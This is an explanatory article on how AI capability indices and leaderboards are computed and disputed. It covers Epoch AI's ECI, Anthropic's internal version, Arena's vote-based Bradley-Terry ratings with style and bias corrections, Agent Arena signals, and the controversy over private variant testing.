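This formula keeps the average at μ and sets the standard deviation to 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)). The fit estimates a separate noise level σ for each benchmark. With σ = 0.1, scores typically fall within 10 percentage points of a prediction of 50%, within 6 points of a prediction of 90% and within 2 points of a prediction of 99%. Besides chance variation, this noise includes discrepancies that arise when a model is unusually good at chess puzzles, for example, or when an evaluator ran it with poor settings, because the equation has no other term for them.

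The noise level and the slope together determine how much a score counts. The information that one score gives about a model's capability is roughly proportional to

α²μ(1 − μ)/σ²

If noise and scores are equal, ARC-AGI counts about seven times as much as WeirdML. A score of 95% counts about a fifth as much as a score of 50% on the same benchmark. As a benchmark saturates, it therefore has less influence on the leading models' index scores, even if no one removes it.

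*A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates the effect with a simplified model of the index. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would determine an AI model's ECI to within ±0.75, while a score of 95% would determine it only to within ±4. This calculation assumes the same noise at every score. If the noise shrank near the ceiling, as it does in Epoch AI's formula, the uncertainty at 95% would be about ±1.7.

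A Bayesian fit also needs priors, which specify which values are plausible before any scores are considered. Epoch AI's priors for capability and difficulty are flat over a very wide range, so they have little effect on the result. Its priors for slope and noise are stronger. They are based on the assumption that benchmarks resemble one another, to a degree estimated from the data, so a benchmark with few scores gets a slope and noise level close to the typical ones. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates, developers or computing power.

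A computer then draws thousands of combinations of values for all the unknowns, each roughly in proportion to its probability. A model's ECI is its average capability across these draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the draws. Given the assumptions of the fit, the true value has a 90% probability of lying in that interval.

The beta distribution can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. The distribution depends on the logarithm of a score's distance to 100%, which is −6.9 for 99.9% and −9.2 for 99.99%, so the higher cut-off would pull a model with a perfect score further up the scale. Yet a model that answers all 50 questions of a test correctly could easily have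 a true success rate of 99%, and the test gives no reason to prefer either cut-off. Changing the cut-off would have made a negligible difference under the earlier least-squares method, which uses plain differences between scores.

### Anchors, intervals and leads

Like an arena's ratings, the capabilities have no natural zero. They have no natural unit either, since doubling all capabilities and difficulties and halving the slopes changes no prediction. Epoch AI therefore needs two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model in proportion:

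ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet)/(C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the second anchor at launch was GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. The current documentation names GPT-5 without specifying a reasoning effort.

Epoch AI applies the formula to each draw separately, so the two anchors have no intervals, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Any error in the distance between the anchors carries over to the scores of models far from them. If the fit had placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet too low, making that distance 5% too large, a model listed at 174 should be at 175.2. All models above 150 would move up, but their order would not change.

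For models released in 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI gives intervals a few points wide. OpenAI's o1 has an ECI of 142.7, with an interval from 140.9 to 143.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The overlap between these intervals doesn't settle whether Gemini is ahead, because some errors affect both models alike. With a Bayesian fit, Epoch AI can estimate the probability that Gemini is ahead by counting the share of draws in which it scores higher.

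Readers can also translate a lead into expected scores. On a benchmark where a model with an ECI of 166 would score 50%, a model at 174 would score 84% if the slope is 0.21 and 65% if it is 0.08. A lead can also be expressed as time. The highest ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a 2-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress.

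### The Rosetta Stone paper

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* set out the index's method in December 2025, after the index was already public. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the work and employs two of the paper's five authors. Epoch AI describes the index itself as its own independent product.

The paper uses the same equation as today's index but estimates it differently.

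| | Ho and colleagues | Current index |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Least squares, with a small penalty on extreme values | Bayesian fit with a beta distribution |
| Noise | Same for every benchmark and score | Separate for each benchmark, smaller near 0% and 100% |
| Reference | WinoGrande, an older language test, with difficulty 0 and slope 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, GPT-5 at 150 |
| Uncertainty | How far one value can move before the fit's error grows by 5% | 90% credible interval |
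| Minimum per model | Four scores | Four scores between 10% and 90% |

Ho and colleagues' central finding is that the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On their scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the June 2024 version) scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. If those two scores are converted to 130 and 150, the pace is about 13 ECI points a year, close to Epoch AI's later figure. The estimate did not depend on a few benchmarks, since the median was 0.54 when the researchers repeated the fit 100 times, dropping some benchmarks at random each time.

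"A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" also tests whether its capability scale predicts results outside the data used to build it. The research organisation METR estimates a "time horizon" for AI models, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given success rate. Capability on the Rosetta scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this horizon, while scores on single benchmarks with enough data accounted for a median of 62%. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so the result supports the scale as a measure of technical ability more than of general ability.

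Other findings are less certain. The computing power needed to train a model to a given capability fell about sixfold a year by the central estimate, but the range ran from no change to a factor of 50. The researchers also found that progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, in simulations with no acceleration, their method still detected one 38% of the time. METR's data lend the finding some support, because the time horizon also began to grow faster in 2024.

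According to the paper itself, the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of new, hard benchmarks. These benchmarks have few high scores, so nearly all of their data lie on the flat lower part of the curve.

### Where the scores come from

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* listed 59 benchmarks and 264 models in September 2026, up from 41 benchmarks in June. Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 itself, among them GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath. It takes the scores for another 32 from other organisations' leaderboards and relies on model developers' reports for the remaining 14.

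The index includes many benchmarks that models saturated long ago, such as MMLU and GSM8K's school mathematics problems. These add almost nothing to a new model's score, but Epoch AI keeps them because they connect today's models with those of 2023. It leaves out models from before 2023 because it has too few scores for them. It also excludes benchmarks that report Elo ratings, because the index's equation needs scores between 0 and 1. Artificial Analysis rescales such ratings instead.

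Two corrections put the remaining scores on a common footing. On a test with four options per question, a model that guesses gets 25%, so Epoch AI moves that score to zero. Some benchmarks have a known share of faulty questions, which a perfect model would get "wrong", and Epoch AI moves the highest achievable score to one. If g is the score from guessing and m is the highest achievable score, the corrected score is

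(s − g)/(m − g)

The first correction lowers a score of 77% on GPQA Diamond to 69%. The second, which accounts for faulty questions, can be much larger. Reviewers found errors in 43% of the questions in the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, so the maximum score is 57%, and a raw score of 40% becomes 70%. If the true error rate were 35%, the corrected score would be 62%. Partly because the correction depends so much on the estimated error rate, a better-checked test is more useful than a correction, and Epoch AI uses only the score from FrontierMath's second version when a model has scores on both.

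A model enters the index only if it has at least four corrected scores between 10% and 90%, and then all its other scores count too. In September, any four scores were enough. The new rule excludes models whose scores give little information about their ability. For example, six scores of 98% on easy tests would show that a model is far above the level of those tests, but not how far. The drawback is that a very strong model can't enter until it has taken four tests hard enough to keep its scores below 90%.

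### One best score per benchmark

If a model has scores from several reasoning effort levels or API providers, Epoch AI keeps only the highest score on each benchmark. It merges results only for models with the same name and release date, so two versions of GPT-4o remain separate entries.

Using the highest score is meant to capture the upper end of what a model can do. Many evaluation errors, such as a faulty provider, a low effort setting or a cut-off answer, make a model look worse than it is. These errors would lower an average over all runs, but they don't affect the highest score as long as one run went well.

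But taking the highest score also selects for luck, as ranking first on a leaderboard does. If evaluators test a model at five equally good settings, each with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, the highest score will be 2.9 points too high on average. Near the middle of the curve, that error corresponds to about 0.6 ECI points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and 1.5 on one as shallow as WeirdML. The score of a model tested at a single setting doesn't have this bias. Adding benchmarks doesn't cancel the difference, because the bias is upward on all of them.

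This example probably overstates the typical effect. Higher reasoning effort usually helps, so the setting with the highest score is often the best one and didn't come first only by chance. The bonus also matters only where models differ in how often evaluators test them. They do, because Epoch AI prioritizes frontier models and covers smaller ones less completely, so the rule may slightly widen the gap between the two groups.

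A model's best mathematics score may come from maximum effort and its best coding score from medium effort, so its ECI can combine a set of scores that no single configuration achieved. The index also doesn't account for the cost of the highest-scoring runs.

### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic has built its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), to check whether its models are improving faster than before. It introduced the AECI in April 2026 in the system card, or safety and capability report, for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic started from Epoch AI's method and added its own results. At the time, the data covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data set, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.

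Anthropic treats each configuration of a model, such as with and without step-by-step reasoning, as a separate entry, and draws the trend over time using the configuration with the highest AECI. This still selects the best result, but only once per model, whereas Epoch AI selects the best result on each benchmark. Luck affects Anthropic's choice less because it partly averages out over a configuration's benchmarks before Anthropic compares configurations. However, each entry has fewer scores. This is less of a problem for Anthropic, which can run hundreds of tests on its own models, than for Epoch AI, which depends largely on other people's results.

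Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the model an AECI of 161.98, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00, based on 46 benchmarks. It lists Claude Opus 5 at 160.73 and Claude Mythos 5 at 159.46. The earlier Opus 5 card listed slightly higher values, 162.1 for Opus 5 and 161.3 for Mythos 5, because Anthropic refits the whole scale for each report. In both cards, the models' intervals overlap almost completely.

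Claude Fable 5.1, which is Mythos 5.1 with additional safeguards, scores 164 on the public index. Both the public scale and Anthropic's internal one put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, but the two-point gap between this score and Anthropic's internal score has no meaning, and Anthropic warns against comparing them. The benchmarks are mostly different, and outsiders can't see the private ones. Anthropic's internal results are also only weakly linked to the public results in its data, because few models and tests connect them.

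The intervals also measure different things. Anthropic refits the scale 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports how much the result varies. For a simple average, this gives an interval about half as wide as one based on drawing a new set of benchmarks of the same size each time. Anthropic says the choice of benchmarks is its greatest source of uncertainty.

Anthropic uses the scale internally to compare rates of progress. The trend became 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep at Mythos Preview, depending on where the change in slope is placed. Later models improved at the earlier rate from that higher level, and Anthropic now regards the jump as a one-time event.

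### Objections and replies

Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may report only a model's favorable scores, and that an index based solely on developer-reported scores would be biased. It says that Epoch's own tests and independent leaderboards report results whether or not they are favorable. Selective reporting is also less of a risk for new models. Of the 14 benchmarks with developer-reported scores, all but the cybersecurity test Cybench date from 2022 or earlier, and a new model scores so high on most of them that they barely affect its ECI. The risk is greater for models from 2023 and 2024, which link the old tests to the new ones.

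Developers can also train a model towards the benchmarks. This distorts the index when some developers do it more than others. If all of them did so equally, the fit would mostly just assign those benchmarks a lower difficulty. Epoch AI concedes that the index overestimates some models for this reason. It also sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index understates the lead of closed models.

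Ho and colleagues looked for such an effect by comparing nine benchmarks that at least one leading developer had reported with ten that none had, all created since 2024. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, with an average p-value of 0.22, so the result is not statistically significant. However, nineteen benchmarks are too few to rule out a modest effect, and averaging over all models could hide a large effect at a single developer.

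The choice of benchmarks effectively weights the index, even though nobody sets weights by hand. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. The current list contains two versions of OSWorld, a test of computer use, and two of ARC-AGI. A model that is good at using a computer would probably do well on both versions of OSWorld, but the fit treats the two scores as independent evidence. This kind of overlap makes the credible intervals narrower than they should be.

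Another objection concerns the spacing of the scale. According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but *General capability* argues that the modelling assumptions dictate these intervals, as they do for IQ. The Rosetta Stone paper supports this view. It replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and the fit was just as good. On the S-shaped curve, going from 50% to 73% takes the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%. On the straight line, the first step takes about 1.5 times as much as the second. The data don't show which shape is right, so the ranking is more trustworthy than a claim that one advance was twice as big as another.

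Finally, a specialised model can excel in its own field and still get a low ECI. Epoch AI acknowledges this and offers separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. These use the general scale, so a mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 170 in mathematics. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167, although Astra was 2 points ahead on the general index.

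## Arena: ranking models by human votes

Both indices need tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Arena instead relies on its users' own requests and votes. It began as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS, and is now a company with separate leaderboards for text, search, documents, images, video and web development. Most leaderboards rank models by votes, but the agent leaderboard, introduced in June 2026, uses a different method.

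### From a prompt to a counted vote

A battle begins when a user types a prompt. Arena picks two models to answer it, and the user votes for one answer or declares a tie before seeing the models' names.

Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, all public models typically have the same chance of being chosen for a battle, though the company makes some adjustments. Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least a fifth of battles are between two public models. Developers can use the remaining places to test unreleased models under anonymous labels, a practice that critics dispute.

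Arena discards some votes before it calculates the ratings, as its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes. It limits the number of battles it keeps for the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also uses a language model to find prompts that could reveal which model is answering, such as "What is your name?", and drops those conversations (under 4% of votes). Since September 2025, it has also removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. These filters don't remove votes from careful users who hold mistaken beliefs.

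A new model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on a leaderboard, and usually gets more. If its opponents are about as strong as it is and their ratings are known exactly, 1,000 votes determine its rating to within about 22 Elo points. That margin is wider than many of the gaps between the top models. In July, Arena (2026) introduced provisional "AutoEval" ratings for models still waiting for votes.

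### The Bradley-Terry fit with three models

If xᵢ is the strength of model i, the Bradley-Terry probability that i beats j is

pᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−(xᵢ − xⱼ)))

If i has beaten j wᵢⱼ times and lost wⱼᵢ times, the log-likelihood of all the votes is, up to a constant, the sum over all pairs of

wᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ ln(1 − pᵢⱼ)

The strengths that maximise this sum, multiplied by 400/ln 10, or about 174, are the ratings in Elo points.

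Suppose models A, B and C have fought 100 battles per pair. A beat B 50 times, lost 30 times and tied 20 times. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) explains that Chatbot Arena's founders counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Under that rule, A's record against B becomes 60–40. B beat C 60–40 and A beat C 75–25, both without ties.

| Pair | Counted result | Elo gap from this pair alone | Elo gap in the fit | Win rate in the fit |
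|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60–40 | 70 | 86 | 62.1% |
| B against C | 60–40 | 70 | 86 | 62.1% |
| A against C | 75–25 | 191 | 172 | 72.9% |

In a Bradley-Terry fit, the gap between A and C must equal the A-to-B gap plus the B-to-C gap. The gaps calculated separately from each pair's results don't meet this requirement, because 70 + 70 is 140, not 191. The fit therefore doesn't match any pair's results exactly, but it does match each model's total wins. For example, A's fitted wins are 62.1 + 72.9 = 135, the same as its counted wins. For a given schedule of battles, the ratings depend only on each model's total wins, not on which opponents it beat.

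Counting ties as half-wins pulls ratings together. Without the 20 ties, A's record against B is 50–30, which corresponds to a gap of 89 Elo points instead of 70. Some statistical models give ties their own probability. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, a judge declares a tie when the difference between two competitors falls below a threshold. Davidson's 1970 model makes ties most likely between equally strong competitors and would keep the gap of 89. Both models have a single parameter for ties, and Ameli and colleagues found that they missed the observed ties by more than 10% on Arena's data. Letting the parameter vary from pair to pair reduced the error about a hundredfold. The half-win rule may still be good enough for a ranking, but it can't distinguish 100 ties from 50 wins each, a difference that might matter to a user choosing between two AI models.

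### Uneven sampling and confidence intervals

Some pairs of models meet far more often than others, because new models have had less time to collect votes and retired ones collect no more. Because the Bradley-Terry model doesn't describe voters perfectly, this imbalance affects the ratings themselves as well as their precision. Suppose A and C had fought 1,000 battles instead of 100, with A still winning 75%. The unweighted fit would then put A 94 points above B instead of 86, although the results between A and B had not changed.

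Since July 2025, Arena has weighted battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear. With weights set by each pair's frequency, the example returns to 86 points. The company says that its scores therefore stay unbiased however it samples the models. The weights can correct for uneven match-ups, but not for differences between the prompts and voters of 2026 and those a model retired in 2024 faced. The weighting also amplifies noise, because each vote in the example's rarer pairs counts ten times as much as one between A and C. Arena saw wider intervals and more ties after the change.

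It used to calculate the intervals by resampling the votes many times and refitting the ratings each time. It now uses a formula, which gives nearly the same intervals with much less computation. With n battles, the variances of the estimated strengths are on the diagonal of

H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹/n

H measures how sharply the likelihood falls on either side of its peak, and Σ measures how much individual battles vary around the fit. In the original three-model example, the 95% interval for A's lead over B runs from about 32 to 140 Elo points. With a hundred times as many votes, it would run from about 81 to 91.

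Anyone can run this calculation on the votes the company has released. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* introduced the open-source package behind the leaderboards in December 2025. A sample run on votes released in July 2025 put Gemini 2.5 Pro first with 1,124 points and an interval of about ±6. Grok 4 came third with 1,093 points and an interval of ±15.

Arena uses such intervals to give each model a "rank spread", the range from its best to its worst possible rank. The best is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper end lies above its lower end. Among the ten models in the sample run, Gemini 2.5 Pro can only be first, while Grok 4 could be anywhere from second to eighth. The rule can leave the order of two models open even when the difference between them is statistically significant at the usual 95% level,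 because their intervals can still overlap slightly.

### Style control

Voters may favour an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. Style control estimates that effect and removes it from the ratings. Arena adds measured features of the two answers to the Bradley-Terry equation. With one feature, it becomes

pᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−(xᵢ − xⱼ + βd)))

where d is the difference in style between the two answers and β is the effect of that difference on voters. The fit estimates β together with the strengths.

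It can separate the two because the same pair of models meets on many prompts, and their difference in style varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose model A gives the longer answer in 80% of its battles with B. It wins 64% of those battles but only 44% of the others, for a total of 60%. The plain fit puts A 70 Elo points ahead. If d is +1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is, the two win rates give β = 71 Elo points and reduce A's lead to 29. At equal length, voters would prefer A about 54% of the time.

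The correction adjusts only for features that Arena measures. The existing controls for length and formatting did not cover sentiment, so Arena added a separate control for it after users saw chatbots become more emotionally expressive. If a developer trains a model to please voters in a way Arena does not measure, the model's score still benefits.

Style control can also overcorrect. Some answers are longer because they cover a case that a shorter answer missed, and voters reward the added content. Because the regression measures length but not content, it attributes some of that reward to length and lowers the score of a model that is thorough for good reasons. Ordinary votes can't separate the two effects, but an experiment that changed the length of an answer without changing its content could.

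Another problem is that β averages over many kinds of requests. In August 2025, Arena noticed that response style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. This may be because longer search answers often report more of what the model found, which makes length harder to separate from substance. On 26 August, three weeks after the search leaderboard opened, Arena made the plain Bradley-Terry model its default while it studied these effects.

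### Battles drawn from ordinary chats

Many people use the site to talk to a single model. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of these direct chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. Votes from these battles have counted towards the leaderboards since 12 May, and the company planned to add the votes cast from March to May over the following month.

The change brought in more votes, from a different kind of battle. These battles start in the middle of a conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder, with more coding and more detailed instructions. Arena discards a battle if the user skips the vote, so every direct battle it counts has a winner. Leaderboard scores could therefore shift slightly even if the models and voters' tastes stayed the same.

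Arena found two biases in these votes. Users favoured the model on the left of the screen, and they favoured models from the same developer as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. For the text, vision, search and document leaderboards, it added a term for each to the equation. If the probability is that of the left model winning, the exponent now contains

x_left − x_right + γD + δS

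plus any style terms. D is 1 in a direct battle and 0 otherwise. S marks which of the two models, if either, shares a developer with the earlier conversation. The fit learns γ and δ from the votes, as it learns β.

The bias towards the left side is less harmful than the other bias if Arena assigns the sides at random. Suppose being on the left is worth 50 Elo points. A model that is 100 points stronger than its opponent then wins 70% of its battles from the left and 57% from the right. Its win rate averages 63.7%, compared with 64.0% without the bias.

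The bias towards the same developer doesn't cancel in this way. Suppose it is worth 40 points, and 30% of a popular developer's direct battles follow a conversation with one of its own models. Its models would gain an average of about 12 points across its direct battles, while a developer whose models few people choose for direct chat would gain almost nothing. Without the correction, a developer's popularity would therefore raise its models' ratings.

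How much of this advantage is bias depends on its cause. A model may benefit because its answer matches the tone of the earlier ones, which has little to do with its quality. But people who chose a Claude model for a direct chat may also like Claude's answers more than voters in general do. In that case, δ removes a real preference.

### Who votes, and on which prompts

Voters are visitors to the site who choose to vote, so they are not a random sample of AI users. On most leaderboards, the voter also wrote the prompt. That person knows best what the request was for but often doesn't know the right answer. The site's founders, LMSYS, still called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric" in slides from 2024. At the time, coding made up 19% of 1.5 million votes.

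Arena can recalculate the ratings using only the votes on certain prompts. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes an early example, which rated prompts on seven criteria, including specificity, domain knowledge and the need for technical accuracy. About a third of all prompts now count as hard. The expert category, added in November 2025, is much narrower, with 5.5% of prompts. Arena selects these prompts based on their depth of reasoning and specificity, not on the voter's qualifications.

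Models with nearly equal overall scores can score differently on expert prompts. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared 139 models on data from 1 December 2025, with style control. In the general ranking, Grok 4.1 scored 1,465 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,460. On expert prompts, Grok scored 1,440 and Claude scored 1,545. Claude's expected win rate against Grok was therefore 49% overall and 65% on expert prompts.

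Models that reason before they answer gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while other models lost a median of 9. The largest gain, 85 points, went to Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning; the same model with extended reasoning gained about 52. Some of that difference may be chance. Expert prompts receive 5.5% of the votes, which widens an interval of ±5 points to about ±21, and the largest of 139 gains is likely to include some luck. The 105-point gap between Claude and Grok is too large to be explained by chance.

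Arena's general ranking averages over whatever people happen to ask. Arena also ranks models in eight occupational categories, including law and government, medicine, and software. A lawyer or a programmer can learn more from the category closest to their work, provided it has enough votes.

### Whether voters notice false claims

For an audit in July 2026, Arena extracted more than 2 million claims from answers in about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. A system of search agents estimated the probability that each claim was true, using only claims checkable on the web. In the text battles, 87% of the claims were true. Answers there averaged five claims each, which works out to about two false claims for every three answers.

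Across models, popularity with voters had only a weak positive correlation with factual accuracy. When accuracy was given more weight, OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's models scored the same or higher, while Anthropic's and Google's scored the same or lower. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply.

The weak correlation suggests that voters miss many false claims or don't mind them much, but this evidence is indirect because Arena's analysis compares the models' overall scores. The correlation would also be weak if voters noticed errors but cared more about other qualities, such as whether an answer addressed the question. A more direct test would count how often voters chose the less accurate of two answers.

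The company now offers a version of the text and search rankings that includes accuracy. For each audited battle, it compares the average probability of truth of the two answers' claims, and the larger the difference, the closer the result is to a full win. It then fits one set of strengths to both kinds of result by minimising

(1 − w) × (misfit to votes) + w × (misfit to accuracy results)

plus a small penalty on extreme values. The default w is 25%. An answer without checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true on the whole and beats one whose claims are mostly false. On accuracy alone, a model could therefore do well by saying nothing, and the votes have to prevent that.

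Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes this setting and style control as two responses to the worry that presentation can win votes for an answer full of errors. Style control reduces the reward for presentation, while the audit checks answers for errors. The standard ranking still excludes the audit, which readers have to switch on. Arena cautions that the audit's checks are more pedantic than most people would be.

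### Agent Arena

Comparing two answers side by side is much less practical when an agent works for an hour and returns a folder of files than when both answers fit on a screen. In Agent Arena, a user therefore works with a single agent, and Arena measures what happens during the session. Arena randomly assigns the agent's main model, called the orchestrator, which decides which tools to use.

In one week around the launch in June 2026, users submitted 160,480 tasks. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%, followed by research, planning, and work with images and video. Three quarters of sessions used at least one tool, and the average session had about 16 tool calls. These tasks are closer to paid work than most chat prompts.

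The first leaderboard averaged five signals:

- confirmed success, from the user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task
- praise vs. complaint, from what the user wrote to the agent
- steerability, or whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it
- bash recovery, or how many commands the agent needed to recover from a failed one
- tool hallucination, or whether the agent called a tool that didn't exist

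For each signal, Arena calculates a "net improvement":

(average result with this model) − (mean of all models' average results)

Models are assigned to users at random, so a strong model's lead can't come from easier tasks or more patient users, except by luck. Recent sessions count more than old ones.

The score is relative to the other models, so it can change even when the model doesn't. If four models succeed on 70%, 60%, 60% and 50% of tasks, the average is 60% and the best model has a net improvement of 10 points. If a fifth model joins with 80%, the average rises to 64% and the 70% model's net improvement falls to 6 points.

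According to Arena (2026), the system may also replace the randomly assigned model mid-session if a response is likely to fail and leave the session broken. If the analysis dropped such sessions or credited them to the replacement, an unreliable model would look better than it is. The approve button may also miss failures, since a user who gives up in frustration may close the page without clicking anything.

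In autumn 2026, Arena redefined two of the signals because they rewarded the wrong behaviour. Steerability had counted only the turns that followed a correction, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. Suppose that, over 100 turns each, users correct one model 10 times and it fixes 7 of the mistakes, and they correct a second model 30 times and it fixes 24. The old score would be 70% for the first model and 80% for the second, even though the first needed fewer corrections. Since 30 September, Arena has scored every turn it can judge, and repeated corrections count more heavily against a model. If the new score were just the share of turns without a correction, the first model would score 90% and the second 70%. Arena says the newest frontier models need fewer corrections, so the change should have helped them most.

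Bash recovery had the same flaw. It covered only sessions in which a command had failed, so flawless work earned no credit. A model that failed on 20 of 100 commands and fixed each failure immediately could beat one that failed twice but needed three attempts to fix each failure. On 12 October, Arena replaced bash recovery with "bash reliability", which counts failures per command.

At the same time, the company changed how it detects failures. Its old rules had treated some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed errors hidden inside chains of commands. A language model now judges each command's purpose and outcome. In its announcement, Arena reports that many models shifted, but it doesn't give the size of the shifts or separate the effect of the new judge from that of the new formula.

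The judge could introduce its own bias. In September, Arena (2026) reported that language models pick their own responses 70% more often than people pick them. The bias in this signal is probably smaller, since the judge has little discretion.

On 18 November, the leaderboard became the Agent Arena Index. Confirmed success is now called task completion, and tool hallucination no longer counts towards the score. The four remaining signals each contribute 25% instead of 20%. Two of them, which make up half of the index, were redefined.

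## The dispute over private testing on Arena

Arena lets developers test unreleased models without publishing the scores. A public dispute over this practice began in April 2025 with a model that was on the leaderboard but that nobody could download.

### Two versions of Llama 4

That month, Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone can download. Arena ranked one of them, Maverick, under the name Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, but Meta had released a different version. After users raised questions, Arena said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also published more than 2,000 battle results, added the released version to the site and announced changes to its policies.

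Willison also quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who said on a podcast that the released version ranked lower on the leaderboard because it had no such tuning. People who downloaded Maverick because of its rank therefore got a model that voters liked less.

### 27 private variants

At the end of April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. They combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks. The team began the study because Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models to users less often than competing models.

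Arena's public data leave out unreleased models. To find them, the researchers collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They asked the models who they were and always voted for a tie. Arena drops conversations with such questions, so these votes should not have affected the ratings. The researchers attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included Arena's leaderboard for image understanding. They found none from academic labs.

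A model's answer about who made it can be wrong. Some of Arena's own experimental routers, programs that pass a prompt on to another model, answered that they were ChatGPT, and two of the 27 attributions to Meta rest on a single answer each. But *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which Arena published under its earlier name, LMArena, does not dispute the count. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, and that it ranked second.

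The two sides disagree about whether Arena had told developers that they could privately test multiple variants. Singh and colleagues call this an unstated policy that only some providers knew about. LMArena answers that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. However, Cohere had submitted none before that period, and at least some of the nine were part of the study. LMArena also says that a future policy will "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants. This suggests that the old rules were unclear on this point, which supports the critics. Deliberate favouritism is harder to establish, since large companies also have more models to test.

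### Luck and real improvement

A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best can find the variant that voters like most, which is a real improvement by Arena's standard, but it can also benefit from a lucky score.

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants and collects about 1,200 votes on each, which gives each score a 95% interval of ±20 points. The standard error is then 20/1.96 = 10.2 points. The expected maximum of ten such scores is 1.54 standard errors above their true level, so the top variant's score will be too high by an average of 1.54 × 10.2, or about 16 points, through luck alone.

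Now suppose that the variants also differ in true strength, with a standard deviation of 10.2 points. The observed scores have a standard deviation of √(10.2² + 10.2²) = 14.4, so the best one is on average 22 points above the mean of the group. If both kinds of variation are normally distributed, the real share of this gain is

σ_true²/(σ_true² + σ_noise²)

which here is one half. The developer has found a variant that is 11 points better than average, and its score is another 11 points too high. Fresh votes would remove the second part but not the first.

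Singh and colleagues simulated variants with ratings scattered around 1,200. In the main text of their paper, testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points, although a summary box still gives about 100 points for ten variants. LMArena correctly objects that the size of the effect depends on a spread that the researchers chose rather than measured on Arena. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, shrinking to zero as new votes come in.

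The paper's appendix gets 17.7 points for the same case by multiplying the standard error of 6.34 points by √(2 ln 50). This approximation is too high for a group of this size. The exact formula gives 14 points, about midway between the two sides' figures.

For 50 variants whose true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points, the appendix gives a "bias" of about 56 points, most of which would remain even with unlimited votes. The exact gain is 47 points, of which 43 come from finding a better variant and only 4 from luck, so it is wrong to call all of it bias. Arena is therefore right that luck plays a small part once a variant has thousands of votes, but the critics are right that a company with many tries has an advantage over one with a single try. In another of the critics' simulations, this advantage lets a weaker family of models outrank a stronger one. Voters may also prefer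 a variant that is no better in any other respect.

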